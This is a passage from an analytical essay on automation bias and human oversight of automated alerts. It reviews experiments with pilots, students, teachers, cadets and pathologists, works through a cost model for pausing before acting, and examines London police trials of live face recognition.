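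The evidence is less settled on what happens when the situation differs from the one in the plan. In one of the experiments that Parks-Stamm and Gollwitzer review, planners responded faster to the right cue but were no more likely than others to respond to similar, wrong ones. In another, people planned not to judge soccer fans negatively and learned that the plan applied only when they heard a tone. The plan affected their responses only then. Yet *More than planned* (Bieleke, Legrand and colleagues, 2018) reports effects in situations that the plan did not mention. Plans can therefore affect behavior beyond their cue, but not reliably. An institution that changes its alert from a red box to a text message would be unwise to assume that the old plan still works.

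### Turning a restraint rule into a plan

Take the rule "I will not rely on the flag alone", for an overseer at a school with a gun detector. As it stands, it names no moment, and it describes something the overseer should refrain from doing. Nobody can see themselves not relying on something. A plan needs a cue that the overseer will certainly see and a response that they can begin at once:

1. If the gun-alert box opens on my screen, then I will open the live camera for that location and say aloud what the person is holding.
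2. If I cannot see a gun on the camera, then I will call the review desk and ask whether the alert still stands.

The first plan gives the overseer an action that takes a few seconds, instead of only something to refrain from, so there is no gap in which to forget. Saying the answer aloud makes it harder to glance at the picture and move on. The outcome of the first plan triggers the second, so the overseer doesn't have to remember a list. Someone must also decide what happens if the picture stays unclear and the review desk doesn't answer. That decision depends on how much harm a delay or a false alarm would do, and the psychology of planning can't settle it. Once the sequence is complete, overseers should rehearse it on the real screen.

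Suppose a colleague sees the alert first, phones the overseer and says there is a boy with a gun outside the gym. The overseer trusts the colleague and calls the police. No box opened on the overseer's screen, so neither plan applied and the overseer broke neither. But the overseer still relied on the flag alone, because the colleague had no other information. A third plan could cover this case if someone thought of it before the call: "If someone tells me about a gun, then I will ask whether they saw it themselves."

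The plan can fail even when the box opens. The overseer may bring up the live camera, see a boy holding something dark at the same angle that caused the false detection, and also mistake it for a gun.

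## Experiments in which people obeyed a false alert

A restraint rule makes a difference only when an alert is wrong and the overseer can find evidence against it. Such moments are rare at work and hard to reconstruct afterwards, so psychologists create them in experiments. They give people an automated aid that usually works, make it fail at a chosen moment and leave the contrary evidence visible.

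### The false engine fire

The closest case to an overseer's restraint rule comes from a flight simulator. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. The simulator's displays were much like those of a Boeing 747-400. As the pilots prepared, the researchers reminded them of five other indicators of an engine fire besides the message on the crew-alerting system. During the flight, that system displayed an engine-fire message, although the other indicators showed a healthy engine.

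Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes an experiment in which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

This experiment comes closer than any other to testing a restraint rule against a live alert. The pilots' answer has the same form as "never arrest on a face match alone", and it concerned the same message they acted on. By their own standard, they made a commission error when they shut down the engine, because they judged it safer to leave it running. A pilot could still defend the shutdown as the cautious choice, since an airliner can keep flying with one engine off and a fire may spread.

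A large gap in the experiment is that the pilots stated their rule only after the flight, and nobody had asked them to adopt it before. People calmly filling in a questionnaire tend to give the textbook answer, and asking about false alarms just after one hints at what that answer should be. Some pilots may never have considered whether one message was enough until someone asked. So the result shows that people can agree with a restraint rule, know which evidence it requires and still act against it. It doesn't show whether pilots who had promised to look for a second sign would have done better.

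A pledge to check the indicators might or might not have helped. The reminder about the five indicators did some of what a pledge would do, and nearly everyone still shut the engine down. Pilots also practise engine fires in training, so they presumably already had a well-rehearsed response to the message, and a new rule would have had to compete with it. On the other hand, a reminder that evidence exists is weaker than a decision to consult it, and much weaker than a rehearsed plan to read out a particular gauge whenever the message appears.

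### Remembering signs that were not there

Mosier and colleagues report that when the pilots described how they had reached their decisions, they were also likely to "remember" cues they would have expected to see but that had not been present. *Aircrews and automation bias*, a follow-up with professional crews, found the same kind of false memory after a false engine fire alert.

Whether a pledge to wait for a second sign would have helped depends on when these memories formed. The message may have made a pilot expect a fire so strongly that the pilot glanced at the panel and saw signs of one. In that case the pilot remembered the rule but wrongly judged it satisfied, so a pledge would not have stopped the shutdown. Alternatively, the pilot may have acted on the message alone and only later filled in the memory with what a real fire would have looked like. Then the pilot had forgotten or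 ignored the rule, and a pledge might have helped. Accounts given after the flight can't establish which happened.

In both cases, people's own reports don't reliably show whether they followed a rule. A detective who writes up an arrest the next morning may sincerely list corroborating evidence that nobody had at the time. A note written before the arrest would be better evidence, because the detective's memory would have had less time to change.

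### Gauges that were never wrong

The pilots might have had reason to doubt the other indicators, for example if they thought a fire had only just started. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick eliminated that reason for doubt in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). They had 80 students keep a moving target centred with a joystick while watching a map and four gauges. The students had to press the correct button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on the map or a gauge entered its red zone.

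Half the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and said what to press. The researchers told them that the aid could miss events or give wrong directions, but that the gauges and map were always accurate. There were 100 events across eight sessions of a little over eight minutes each. The aid announced 88 correctly, missed six and gave wrong directions for six.

Skitka's report to NASA gives the average results, which come to these percentages:

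| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events that the aid failed to announce | 41% | 3% |
| Followed wrong directives | 65% | not applicable |
| Responded correctly to the 88 events that the aid announced correctly | 94% | 82% |
| Responded correctly to all 100 events | 89% | 84% |

Only one student resisted all six wrong directives, and nearly a quarter followed every one. The aid was still useful, because its users gave about eleven more correct responses on the events it handled properly and about six fewer on the other twelve.

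Obeying the aid was usually reasonable, since 88 of its 94 directives were right. Most alerts about rare threats are false, so the 65% is not a forecast of how overseers would respond to a gun detector. It is better evidence of how an overseer responds to the first serious mistake by a system that is nearly always right. The students' errors are striking because a glance at an infallible gauge on the same screen would have settled whether the aid was right.

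A later experiment in the same series tested something closer to a rule adopted in advance. The researchers told some students that they *must* verify every directive and told others only that they could. The first group still followed an average of 3.31 of six wrong directives, not reliably fewer than the second group's 3.84. However, the researchers imposed the rule, and the students may never have adopted it themselves.

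### Why people follow the aid

The simplest explanation is that following the aid saves people the work of reading the gauges. Skitka and colleagues connect this with "social loafing", people's tendency to try less hard when they share a task, and suggest that people treat a computer as a member of the team. In the gauge experiment, students who felt more strongly that the aid let them offload responsibility also followed more wrong directives, with a correlation of 0.66. The explanation also fits a study mentioned in Aviation Today, in which 75% of crews with auto-sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots who had to work through a paper checklist.

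If effort is the problem, people should use contrary evidence properly once they have it. Skitka's scenario studies tested this. In one, seventy students imagined flying a twin-engine aircraft after a bang and a smell of smoke. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, while the gauges showed engine 2 failing. The students chose which engine to shut down 18 times, and each time the researchers told them how reliable the computer and the gauges were. On a scale from −1 (always siding with the gauges) to +1 (always siding with the computer), the average was 0.01, and the students generally followed whichever source was more reliable. Similar studies about a car and a nuclear plant also found no general preference for the computer.

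Skitka concludes that people in the earlier experiments had probably not looked at the gauges, rather than looked and discounted them. This is the most encouraging explanation for an overseer, because people who look will mostly draw the right conclusion, so the if-then plan to open the live camera should work well. A bare pledge not to rely on the alert could still fail, because it doesn't make anyone look. But the scenarios were easier than real oversight, because the students had no other task and knew the exact reliability of each source, which an overseer almost never does.

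Participants also preferred action in the car and nuclear scenarios, where one source indicated that action was needed and the other implied that nothing was wrong. In the nuclear study, 61 students leaned toward the computer when it indicated that a shutdown was needed (0.36) and toward the gauges when they did (−0.38). This preference for action was stronger when an overheating reactor could release radiation. In the car study, it appeared when the driver could stop in a safe neighbourhood and disappeared when stopping was dangerous.

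This is a particular problem for restraint rules. Alerts usually call for action, which gives them an advantage over quiet gauges regardless of who or what issued them. The advantage seems to grow with the harm that might follow from doing nothing, and for a gun alert that harm is extremely large. The drivers held back because of the danger to themselves, but when police act on a false gun alert, most of the danger falls on the person they stop.

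#### Too much trust

Another explanation is that people see the contrary evidence but believe the machine instead. Skitka and colleagues suggest that people treat computers as authorities, much as they defer to experts. A pilot who has not followed events closely may also doubt their own grasp of the situation before doubting the equipment. If this is right, a plan to check the camera won't help much, because the overseer will look, see no gun and call the police anyway. That would be the strong form of automation bias that Jovchevski and colleagues describe. A pledge not to act without corroboration could still work, but only if the overseer kept it while believing the alert was true. Accurate figures on how often the system errs should help more.

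The evidence for excess trust is mixed. Students who thought the aid made them more accurate followed more wrong directives, with a correlation of 0.59. Yet the students underestimated the aid on average, guessing that about 82% of its directives were right when the true figure was 94%. They followed it even though they knew that the gauges were perfect. Skitka's text and table also appear to disagree about whether students who rated the aid as more reliable made more or fewer errors. Even a clear correlation would be hard to interpret, because students who caught the aid's mistakes would have rated it lower afterwards.

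#### Seeing evidence that fits

An alert can also change how an overseer interprets the remaining evidence. An overseer who already expects a fire or a gun may check and see one that isn't there. The pilots' false memories suggest something like this. *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (Mosier, 2009) argues that many, perhaps most, errors of judgment in electronic cockpits are failures to notice one item that doesn't fit the rest of the picture. In its best-known example, which involved no alert, an Airbus A320 crashed near Strasbourg after its pilots apparently entered "−33" to descend at 3.3 degrees. The aircraft was in a different mode, in which the same digits meant 3,300 feet per minute.

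In an experiment with physicians, an AI system labelled fictitious patients as either highly or barely sensitive to a treatment. The doctors then treated a series of patients and saw who recovered, which gave them enough evidence to tell that the labels were wrong. They still judged the treatment less effective for the patients labelled as less sensitive, according to Digital Health Insights. In a second experiment, patients recovered just as often without the treatment, but the doctors did not notice that it had no effect. An earlier study found similar results in people with no medical training.

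The results are consistent with these doctors either trusting the label too much or misreading the outcomes because of it. They also show that Skitka's optimism has a limit. Her scenarios gave the contrary evidence in a single sentence, whereas the doctors had to piece it together from one patient after another, much like a detective reading through a case file.

If people see what an alert leads them to expect, a pledge to corroborate alerts won't protect against false ones. The overseer will believe they have corroborated the false alert and act on it with more confidence. Trying harder to keep the pledge would not help. Someone who doesn't know what the alert said would have to do the check, or the overseer would have to ask a question whose answer is less easily swayed by expectation, such as what the temperature gauge reads instead of whether it confirms a fire.

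All three processes could affect the same person within a minute, and we can't tell from the older experiments how much each contributes. Those experiments also used simple warning systems and were run long before people asked language models for advice.

### Teachers and harsh marks from an AI

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed education experts a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong score, which the experts could revise. The researchers chose at random whether to say that a person or an AI had given the score, and whether the score was too harsh or too lenient. The experts were 1,339 working teachers in Greece, and everything they needed for the task was on the screen, according to the news site Silicon Canals. In one version, the work deserved eight points but was given five, although the ticks beside its parts added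 up to eight.

The teachers corrected lenient scores about equally often whether the scores were labelled as an AI's or a colleague's, but they were less likely to correct a harsh score if they believed it came from an AI. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports that this widened the "grading fairness gap", the distance between the revised score and the right one, by 22%. For example, if harshly marked work ended up one point too low on average when teachers believed a colleague had marked it, it would end up 1.22 points too low when they believed an AI had.

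If the teachers had only been saving effort by checking AI scores less carefully, they would have missed more lenient errors as well as more harsh ones. Megalokonomou interprets the pattern as a selective form of trust, in which people take strictness in an AI, but not leniency, as a sign of competence. Yet the teachers said they distrusted AI, even though they accepted its harsh mistakes, according to Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*. The pilots' questionnaire answers were similarly at odds with what they did.

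The teachers least likely to challenge a harsh AI score were younger, had postgraduate degrees or described themselves as confident with technology. A school might well choose such a teacher to oversee a new detector, and that teacher might readily sign a pledge to be sceptical of it.

The 22% is far below the pilots' near-total obedience, but it measures only how much more teachers defer to an AI than to a colleague, and they may leave many of a colleague's errors uncorrected too. The experiment also did not involve an alert or an emergency. It is relevant to oversight mainly because a harsh mark, like a face match or a gun flag, is an adverse judgment about somebody. People may believe a machine most readily when its judgment is harsh, which is when restraint rules have to work. It is a guess, though, that this asymmetry extends beyond school marks.

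### Cadets who seldom followed wrong advice

Not every experiment finds such obedience. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they judged ten more aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most of these rounds, they gave an answer, received advice that they believed came from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The advice was sometimes wrong.

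Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias in the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to identify the aircraft themselves. Across all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time and civilians 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

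Even the civilians' rate is much lower than the 65% in the gauge experiment. One likely reason is that these participants had committed to an answer before the advice arrived, while Skitka's students often learned of an event from the aid. Most overseers are in the students' position, because the alert draws their attention to the case. The count also leaves out participants who had already chosen the wrong answer when the wrong advice arrived, since they could not switch to it.

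Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the cadets' advantage, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The groups differed in other ways. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the civilians only 52%, barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Adjusting for practice scores should remove some of this difference, but five rounds measure skill only roughly. The researchers also surveyed the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and the cadets earned a little course credit for taking part.

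Whether the advice came from an AI or a human made little difference in either group. Cadets changed their answers in 6.5% of rounds with AI advice and 6.1% with human advice, and the civilians' rates were 12.1% and 11.1%. Neither difference was statistically reliable, though the larger survey from which the civilians came did find a reliable difference. Cadets switched almost twice as often when they were told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when they were told that testing was still under way (8.5% against 4.6%). General attitudes to AI did not predict who followed wrong advice, which is another reason not to judge overseers by how sceptical they sound.

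Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which they treat as evidence of too little trust. That figure is probably misleading because it seems to include rounds in which people had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The number of rounds in the calculation is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice.

Radiology offers firmer evidence that experts can trust an AI too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave professional radiologists an AI's predictions. This did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, partly because they gave the predictions too little weight. So people don't always obey machines, and an overseer who distrusts an alert may need a rule that requires a response more than one that restrains it.

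The radiologists' second mistake, which matters for corroboration, was to treat the AI's prediction and their own information as statistically independent, although the two overlapped.

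## What time pressure adds

Alerts often come with a deadline, or at least a feeling of urgency. Giving overseers longer to decide could protect a restraint rule if hurry makes people drop it, but will help only a little if they drop it even when they aren't rushed. Researchers have tested the effect of hurry by giving people the same task and automated aid with and without a countdown.

### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

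The most detailed test on experts is an experiment with 28 people who work with pathology samples, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) first reported the experiment, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) analysed it further. Participants estimated the percentage of tumor cells in a tissue image. That percentage determines whether some genetic tests on the tissue will be reliable.

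Each participant judged 20 images alone. After a two-week break, they judged the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images came with a 10-second countdown. The AI was a working system that was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

To measure how often the AI misled people, the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one type of DNA test. In 38 of 560 judgments (7%), an expert who had been right alone was wrong with the AI, which was also wrong. Nineteen of these errors came with the countdown and 19 without it. In another 29 cases, an expert corrected a mistake after receiving correct advice from the AI.

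The severity of an error is how far the final estimate was from the truth. The 38 errors were off by an average of 19.4 percentage points without the countdown and 27.8 with it. Suppose 20% of the cells are tumor cells and two experts both said 22% when working alone. With the AI's advice, one says 30% and the other 50%. Each has made one error, but the severities are 10 and 30 points. An arrest on a face match either happens or doesn't, so for a restraint rule the frequency of errors matters more than their severity.

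The experiment is too small to show whether the countdown changed the frequency or severity of errors. With 19 errors in each set of 280 judgments, the margin of uncertainty on the difference is about 4 percentage points in each direction, and probably wider because each expert contributed 20 judgments. The countdown could therefore have raised the error rate from 7% to 11% without the experiment detecting it. The gap in severity is about 1.3 times its standard error, so chance could easily have produced it. Rosbach and colleagues ran no significance tests on the 38 errors and acknowledge that there may have been too few to detect an effect on frequency. They also note that time pressure in a real laboratory comes from a backlog of cases rather than a time limit on each one.

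The AI may not have caused all 38 errors. The experts' unaided estimates were off by about 14 points on average, so some would also have crossed the 25% line if the experts had repeated the task without the AI. A group that did so would have shown how many.

The evidence that the countdown made people rely more on the AI is firmer, because it uses nearly all the judgments. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI's estimate) to 1 (adopting it), average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54. When the AI's estimate was 10 points higher, the expert's final estimate was 4.1 points higher without the countdown and 4.8 points higher with it. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports that the experts' confidence hardly changed, going from 3.65 to 3.63 on a five-point scale. The added reliance did no harm on balance, since under the countdown the experts' average error was 12.2 points with the AI and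 15.3 without it.

### Puzzles, hotel reviews and faces

A larger experiment did find that people accepted wrong advice more often when hurried. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024) had 316 people solve logic puzzles in which they prescribed medicines to sick aliens. Some saw an AI's recommendation along with the puzzle. When the AI's answer was wrong or only second best, these people gave the same answer 41% of the time without timers and 59% of the time with them. Each puzzle's timer ran for 60 seconds, but people could continue after it ran out.

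This is compatible with the pathology result, though the two seem to conflict. The same proportional increase would have raised the pathologists' error rate from 7% to about 10%, which is within that experiment's margin of uncertainty.

Under time pressure, puzzle-solvers with AI spent 41 seconds per puzzle instead of 76, while their accuracy fell only from 77% to 74%. Among people without AI, accuracy fell from 66% to 51%.

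In an earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, 159 people alternated between blocks with and without a timer. Agreement with bad advice rose from 51% without the timer to 56% with it, an increase too small to be reliable. People who had worked with a timer kept working fast after it was gone. If overseers behave similarly, those who learn the job on busy shifts may check just as little on quiet ones.

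In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked 302 people whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants answered, saw an AI's verdict, and could then change their answer. The AI was wrong on half of the reviews. In one condition, participants earned a bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds. They took about 20 seconds on average, compared with 30 without a limit, so most had time to spare. One wrote, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it."

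When the AI's verdict came with a written explanation, the time limit made people worse at both resisting wrong advice and accepting correct advice. They had become less able to tell good advice from bad, rather than simply more obedient. Haduong and Smith also raised the stakes by deducting 80 cents for every mistake. People then spent 40% longer on their first answer, but overall accuracy hardly changed, because people can barely tell these reviews apart even when they take more care.

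*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) reports the experiment closest to police work. The researchers showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether both photographs showed the same person. Participants then saw the answer of a simulated recognition system, which they knew was right 92.3% of the time, and gave a final answer. They changed their answer on 17.7% of the pairs shown for 2 seconds and 14.8% of those shown for 10. This was partly because their first answers were less accurate after a shorter look, which left more for the system to correct.

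When the system was wrong, its verdict cut people's accuracy by 44% after a 2-second look and by 31% after a 10-second look. That difference was not statistically reliable, and the system made only two errors at each viewing time. Confidence had a clearer effect. People who had only guessed switched to the system's wrong answer 33% of the time, compared with 7% for people who had felt sure. A short look may therefore harm accuracy by leaving people without a firm opinion of their own.

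A deadline can make the failure worse, but the failure also happens without one. In all of these experiments, people also accepted wrong advice when they had more time or no limit. Detectives have made arrests based on a face match months after receiving it.

### What people do differently in a hurry

People under time pressure look at less of the evidence. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021), 45 people searched X-ray images of bags for guns and knives. They had to uncover each image piece by piece with a mouse, so the researchers could measure how much they examined. People with 5 seconds per bag searched faster than people with 10, but when there was no weapon, they stopped after uncovering less of the image. They judged 83.7% of the bags correctly, compared with 90.4% for those with 10 seconds.

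In a simulated medical task, Rieger and Manzey found that people searched less when they were hurried and when they had a highly reliable automated aid (*Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*). The short time limit hurt performance only among people working without the aid.

Time pressure seems to make people depend more on an aid in some tasks but not in others. The luggage screeners did not depend on theirs more when hurried, perhaps because it was right only 85% of the time and they did slightly better without it. *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* reports that hurried people depended more on the aid in a simulated drone task, and that this helped when the aid was highly reliable. People with plenty of time may ignore a very good aid and do worse than the aid would alone, according to *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*.

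The luggage experiment also shows that an institution can influence which error people make by choosing how to treat unanswered alerts. Hurry increased missed weapons by 9.4 percentage points and false alarms by 4.0. But Rieger and colleagues had told participants that failing to answer in time counted as "no weapon", so running out of time could produce only omission errors. If a school's system forwards every unanswered gun alert to the police, running out of time will produce commission errors instead.

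#### More weight on whatever came first

People often start from the first answer they encounter and adjust it as they think, which psychologists call anchoring. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that hurried people stop adjusting too soon and so end up closer to the AI's recommendation. In their second experiment, under time pressure, people who had to answer before seeing the recommendation agreed with bad advice 44% of the time, compared with 59% for people who saw the recommendation at once.

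A person who has already formed an opinion may hold on to it when hurried. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) had people answer first, then limited their time to weigh the AI's suggestion. People followed the suggestion more when they had longer to consider it. For an overseer, however, the alert usually comes first, so haste probably makes the overseer more likely to follow it.

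#### Waiting as a choice with victims

A restraint rule treats waiting as the safe option, but an overseer who pictures a gunman in a corridor may see waiting as a decision to let people be hurt. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) simulated this conflict in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*. Thirty-six military cadets and officers had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to launch a drone attack. In the hardest scenarios, attacking could harm civilians and holding back could harm allied troops.

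Participants attacked in about 60% of these scenarios, and the researchers report that neither the time limit nor AI advice affected how often they did so. But people felt slightly less responsible for their decisions when they had 4 seconds instead of 15 (70.8 against 73.3 on a scale from −100 to 100). AI advice lowered their sense of responsibility more, from 75.2 to 69.1. The experiment did not measure how harmful waiting seemed to them, so the idea that a deadline makes restraint feel like harming someone remains plausible but untested.

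### When a pause is worth its cost

Waiting sometimes leads to deaths, so a rule that always requires it would be bad. Let p be the probability that the alert is true, F the harm from acting on a false alert, and D the harm from delay when the alert is true. Suppose for now that a pause always reveals whether the alert is true, and that pausing over a false alert does no harm.

Acting at once costs F if the alert is false, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Waiting costs D if the alert is true, so its expected cost is p × D. Waiting is therefore better when

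(1 − p) × F > p × D

or, after dividing both sides by p × F, when

D ÷ F < (1 − p) ÷ p

In the earlier example of a rare threat, 90 alerts were true and 999 were false, so p was about 8%. The right-hand side is then 999 ÷ 90, or about 11. Acting at once is better only if delaying on a true alert does more than 11 times as much harm as acting on a false one.

D is only the extra harm that the delay allows. Suppose a school shooting is 50 times as bad as sending armed police after an innocent student. If ten seconds spent looking at a live camera would let a tenth of the shooting's harm happen, D is 5 times F. That is less than 11 times F, so the overseer should look before calling the police. Using the full 50 for D would wrongly favor calling immediately. A ten-minute wait could well push D above 11 times F, so a sensible rule would limit how long the pause may last.

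Real checks also make mistakes. Take the check from the earlier example, which confirms 90% of real threats and 5% of false alerts. Waiting now carries the further risk of dismissing a real threat, at a cost M, and it prevents only 95% of the false actions. It is better than acting at once when

(1 − p) × 0.95 × F > p × (0.9 × D + 0.1 × M)

If M is 50 times F, the break-even value of D falls from about 11 to about 6 times F. The ten-second look is still worthwhile, but only narrowly. A check that merely repeats the alert adds delay with no benefit.

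### How breaking the rule can seem rational

An overseer can get this calculation right and still reach the wrong decision by starting from the wrong p. Suppose the overseer has heard that the detector catches 90% of threats and takes this to mean that an alert is 90% likely to be true. With D at 5 times F, and assuming again that the check is perfect, the expected costs as multiples of F are:

| | If the alert were 90% likely to be true | At the actual 8% |
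|---|---|---|
| Acting at once | 0.1 | 0.92 |
| Waiting | 4.5 | 0.4 |

This overseer thinks waiting would do 45 times as much expected harm as acting, but acting would actually do more than twice as much as waiting. At 90% confidence, acting at once would make sense even if a false action were eight times as bad as the delay.

This overseer remembers the rule and knows that no corroboration has arrived, but believes that following the rule would be reckless. A sincere pledge to be careful won't help, because acting now seems careful. It might help to know how many of the detector's past alerts were real.

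However, a person in a hurry may not use that information well. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft gave people either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject automated advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. People were more accurate when they could see more of the basis for the advice, but this did not remove the harm done by the shorter limit. An institution would do better to work out the break-even point for each action and length of delay in advance, and write it into the rule.

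Even then, the answer holds only while the threat is as rare as the institution assumed. If a student has made a credible threat that morning, the chance of a gun might be 1 in 20 instead of 1 in 1,000. An alert from the same detector would then be right about 83% of the time. If D is 5 times F, the overseer should act at once.

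## Live alerts observed in use in London and at a Maryland school

In nearly all of these experiments, the person who received the alert also decided what to do. At work, an alert often reaches several people at once, and any of them may be able to start a response. Two cases show how restraint rules work in those conditions. In London, a researcher watched police use live face recognition on six days, and the resulting report lists what officers did about the alerts. At a school in Maryland, staff cancelled a false gun alert within two minutes, but armed police still came.

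### Forty-two alerts in London

Live face recognition compares the faces of people walking past a camera with images on a watchlist of people the police are looking for. London's Metropolitan Police tested it ten times between 2016 and 2019. *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) describes the last six tests, in Stratford, Soho and Romford, from the briefings to the debriefings.

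The software scored each comparison from 0 to 1 for similarity and raised an alert at 0.55 or above. Officers in a control room, usually a van, then compared the two pictures. If they thought the pictures probably showed the same person, they radioed a description to officers nearby, who stopped the person and asked for proof of identity. Officers were supposed to do all this before making any arrest.

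Officers heard at every briefing that an alert is "never treated as a sole indication that a positive match has ..." and that they had to make further checks, for example with a mobile fingerprint scanner. So they had heard the rule shortly before they needed it, unlike a detective who may have read a directive two years ago or not at all. But they may not have adopted the rule, and some briefings also undercut it. At the first Stratford test, an officer called the technology "100% effective in spotting those uploaded into the system".

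The system raised 46 alerts. Fussey and Murray left out three that came before officers were in position and one repeat, and the other 42 ended as follows:

| What happened | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Officers rejected the match | 16 |
| Officers tried to stop the person but lost them in the crowd | 4 |
| Officers stopped the person, who was not the one on the watchlist | 14 |
| Officers stopped the person, who was the one on the watchlist | 8 |

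Of the 22 completed stops, 14 (64%) were of the wrong person. Only 8 of the 42 alerts (19%) were confirmed as correct, but nobody knows how many of the 16 rejected alerts and the four for people lost in the crowd were also correct.

Even a correct match could be a poor reason for a stop. One of the eight people was no longer wanted but was still on the watchlist, which was out of date. Another said the courts had already dealt with the listed offence, and the police arrested that person for a lesser one.

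Officers became more willing to reject matches. They acted on each of the first seven usable alerts, including all five at Stratford, all of them wrong. Midway through the third test, they rejected a match for the first time, because the woman on the watchlist was much older than the person on camera. From then on, they rejected 16 of 35. Fussey and Murray attribute the change to officers' growing confidence in their own judgment. By then, the officers had also seen the system fail repeatedly, and the briefings had become less boastful. The rule stayed the same throughout, so it can't explain the change.

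The similarity scores could have helped officers judge the alerts. Fussey and Murray list the scores for the 17 completed stops in Soho and Romford. All six matches that scored 0.61 or more were correct, but only two of the 11 that scored 0.60 or less were. A threshold of 0.61 would have prevented all nine mistaken stops on those four days and missed two of the eight correct ones. This threshold is chosen after the event from only 17 stops, so it might do much worse on the next 17. Still, an officer who knew only that an alert had sounded could not tell a score of 0.55 from one of 0.83, and the two called for very different treatment.

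### The presumption to intervene

Fussey and Murray identify a "presumption to intervene", meaning that officers tended to stop people unless something prevented it. The way the officers shared the work contributed to this tendency.

Control-room officers sometimes radioed a description of the person while they were still deciding whether the match was credible. This was reasonable because it gave them time to think and let their colleagues start looking before the person disappeared. But each time, officers on the street tried to stop the person, even when the control room later rejected the match. In Romford, on the coldest day of the winter, the control room described someone in a black coat with a fur hood. Officers tried to stop this person but could not find them in the crowd, and the control room concluded only afterwards that the match was probably wrong.

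The radio message did not make clear whether colleagues should watch the person or stop them. Fussey and Murray suggest separating the two instructions. A message that meant "keep this person in sight" would preserve most of the benefit of the early warning and leave open whether to stop them.

Officers also began to intervene when those in the van could not agree about a match, as happened at the second Romford test. At the second Soho test, two officers saw the same alert on a screen. One compared the pictures and decided that the ages didn't fit, but the other had already left the van and stopped the man, who turned out to be the person on the watchlist. A more careful procedure would have let him go. Fussey and Murray reply that the same haste would have been a mistake with the rest of that day's alerts, because this was the only confirmed match.

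At Romford, officers on the street also had handheld devices that received each alert at the same moment as the control room. The devices were meant to provide a second check by letting an officer look at the person and reject a match that the control room had accepted. Officers never used them this way. Instead, they often acted on a match that the control room had rejected or was still considering. At the second Romford test, street officers made the decision to stop someone at least five times. Two of those five stops were of the right person, about the same success rate as the other 17 stops, six of which were right.

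"Overruled" may be too strong a word for some of these stops. In one case, the control room was too busy with the previous alert to deal with the new one. In another, it rejected the match only after officers had stopped someone, a 14-year-old boy in school uniform who was not on the watchlist. Five plainclothes officers surrounded him and led him by the wrists to a side street, and he was visibly distressed.

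A second check reduces mistakes only if both checkers must agree. Suppose two officers each wrongly accept 20% of false matches, and their mistakes are independent. If both have to accept a match before anyone acts, they act on 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of the false matches. If either can act alone, they act on 1 − (0.8 × 0.8), or 36%, nearly double the rate for one officer. The handheld devices were supposed to create the first arrangement but in practice created something close to the second. The devices also displayed possible matches that scored below 0.55, so officers on the street had weaker evidence than the control room.

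Time to assess an alert was short throughout. At Stratford, officers stood so close to the cameras that a person who triggered an alert would walk past them within seconds. Officers who stood further away gave the control room longer to think but were more likely to lose the person. Faulty equipment made this worse. When both the radio and the tablets failed in Soho, an officer decided very quickly and ran after the matched person. It was the wrong person, and a later review found important differences between the two matched pictures.

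### Is a stop a breach of the rule or a way of keeping it?

The Metropolitan Police declined to respond to the report, but an obvious defence of the officers is that a stop is itself the identity check. The rule required officers to make further checks, and a passport or fingerprint is full corroboration because it does not derive from the alert. On this view, an officer who stops someone after an alert is following the rule, and would break it only by arresting them without checking.

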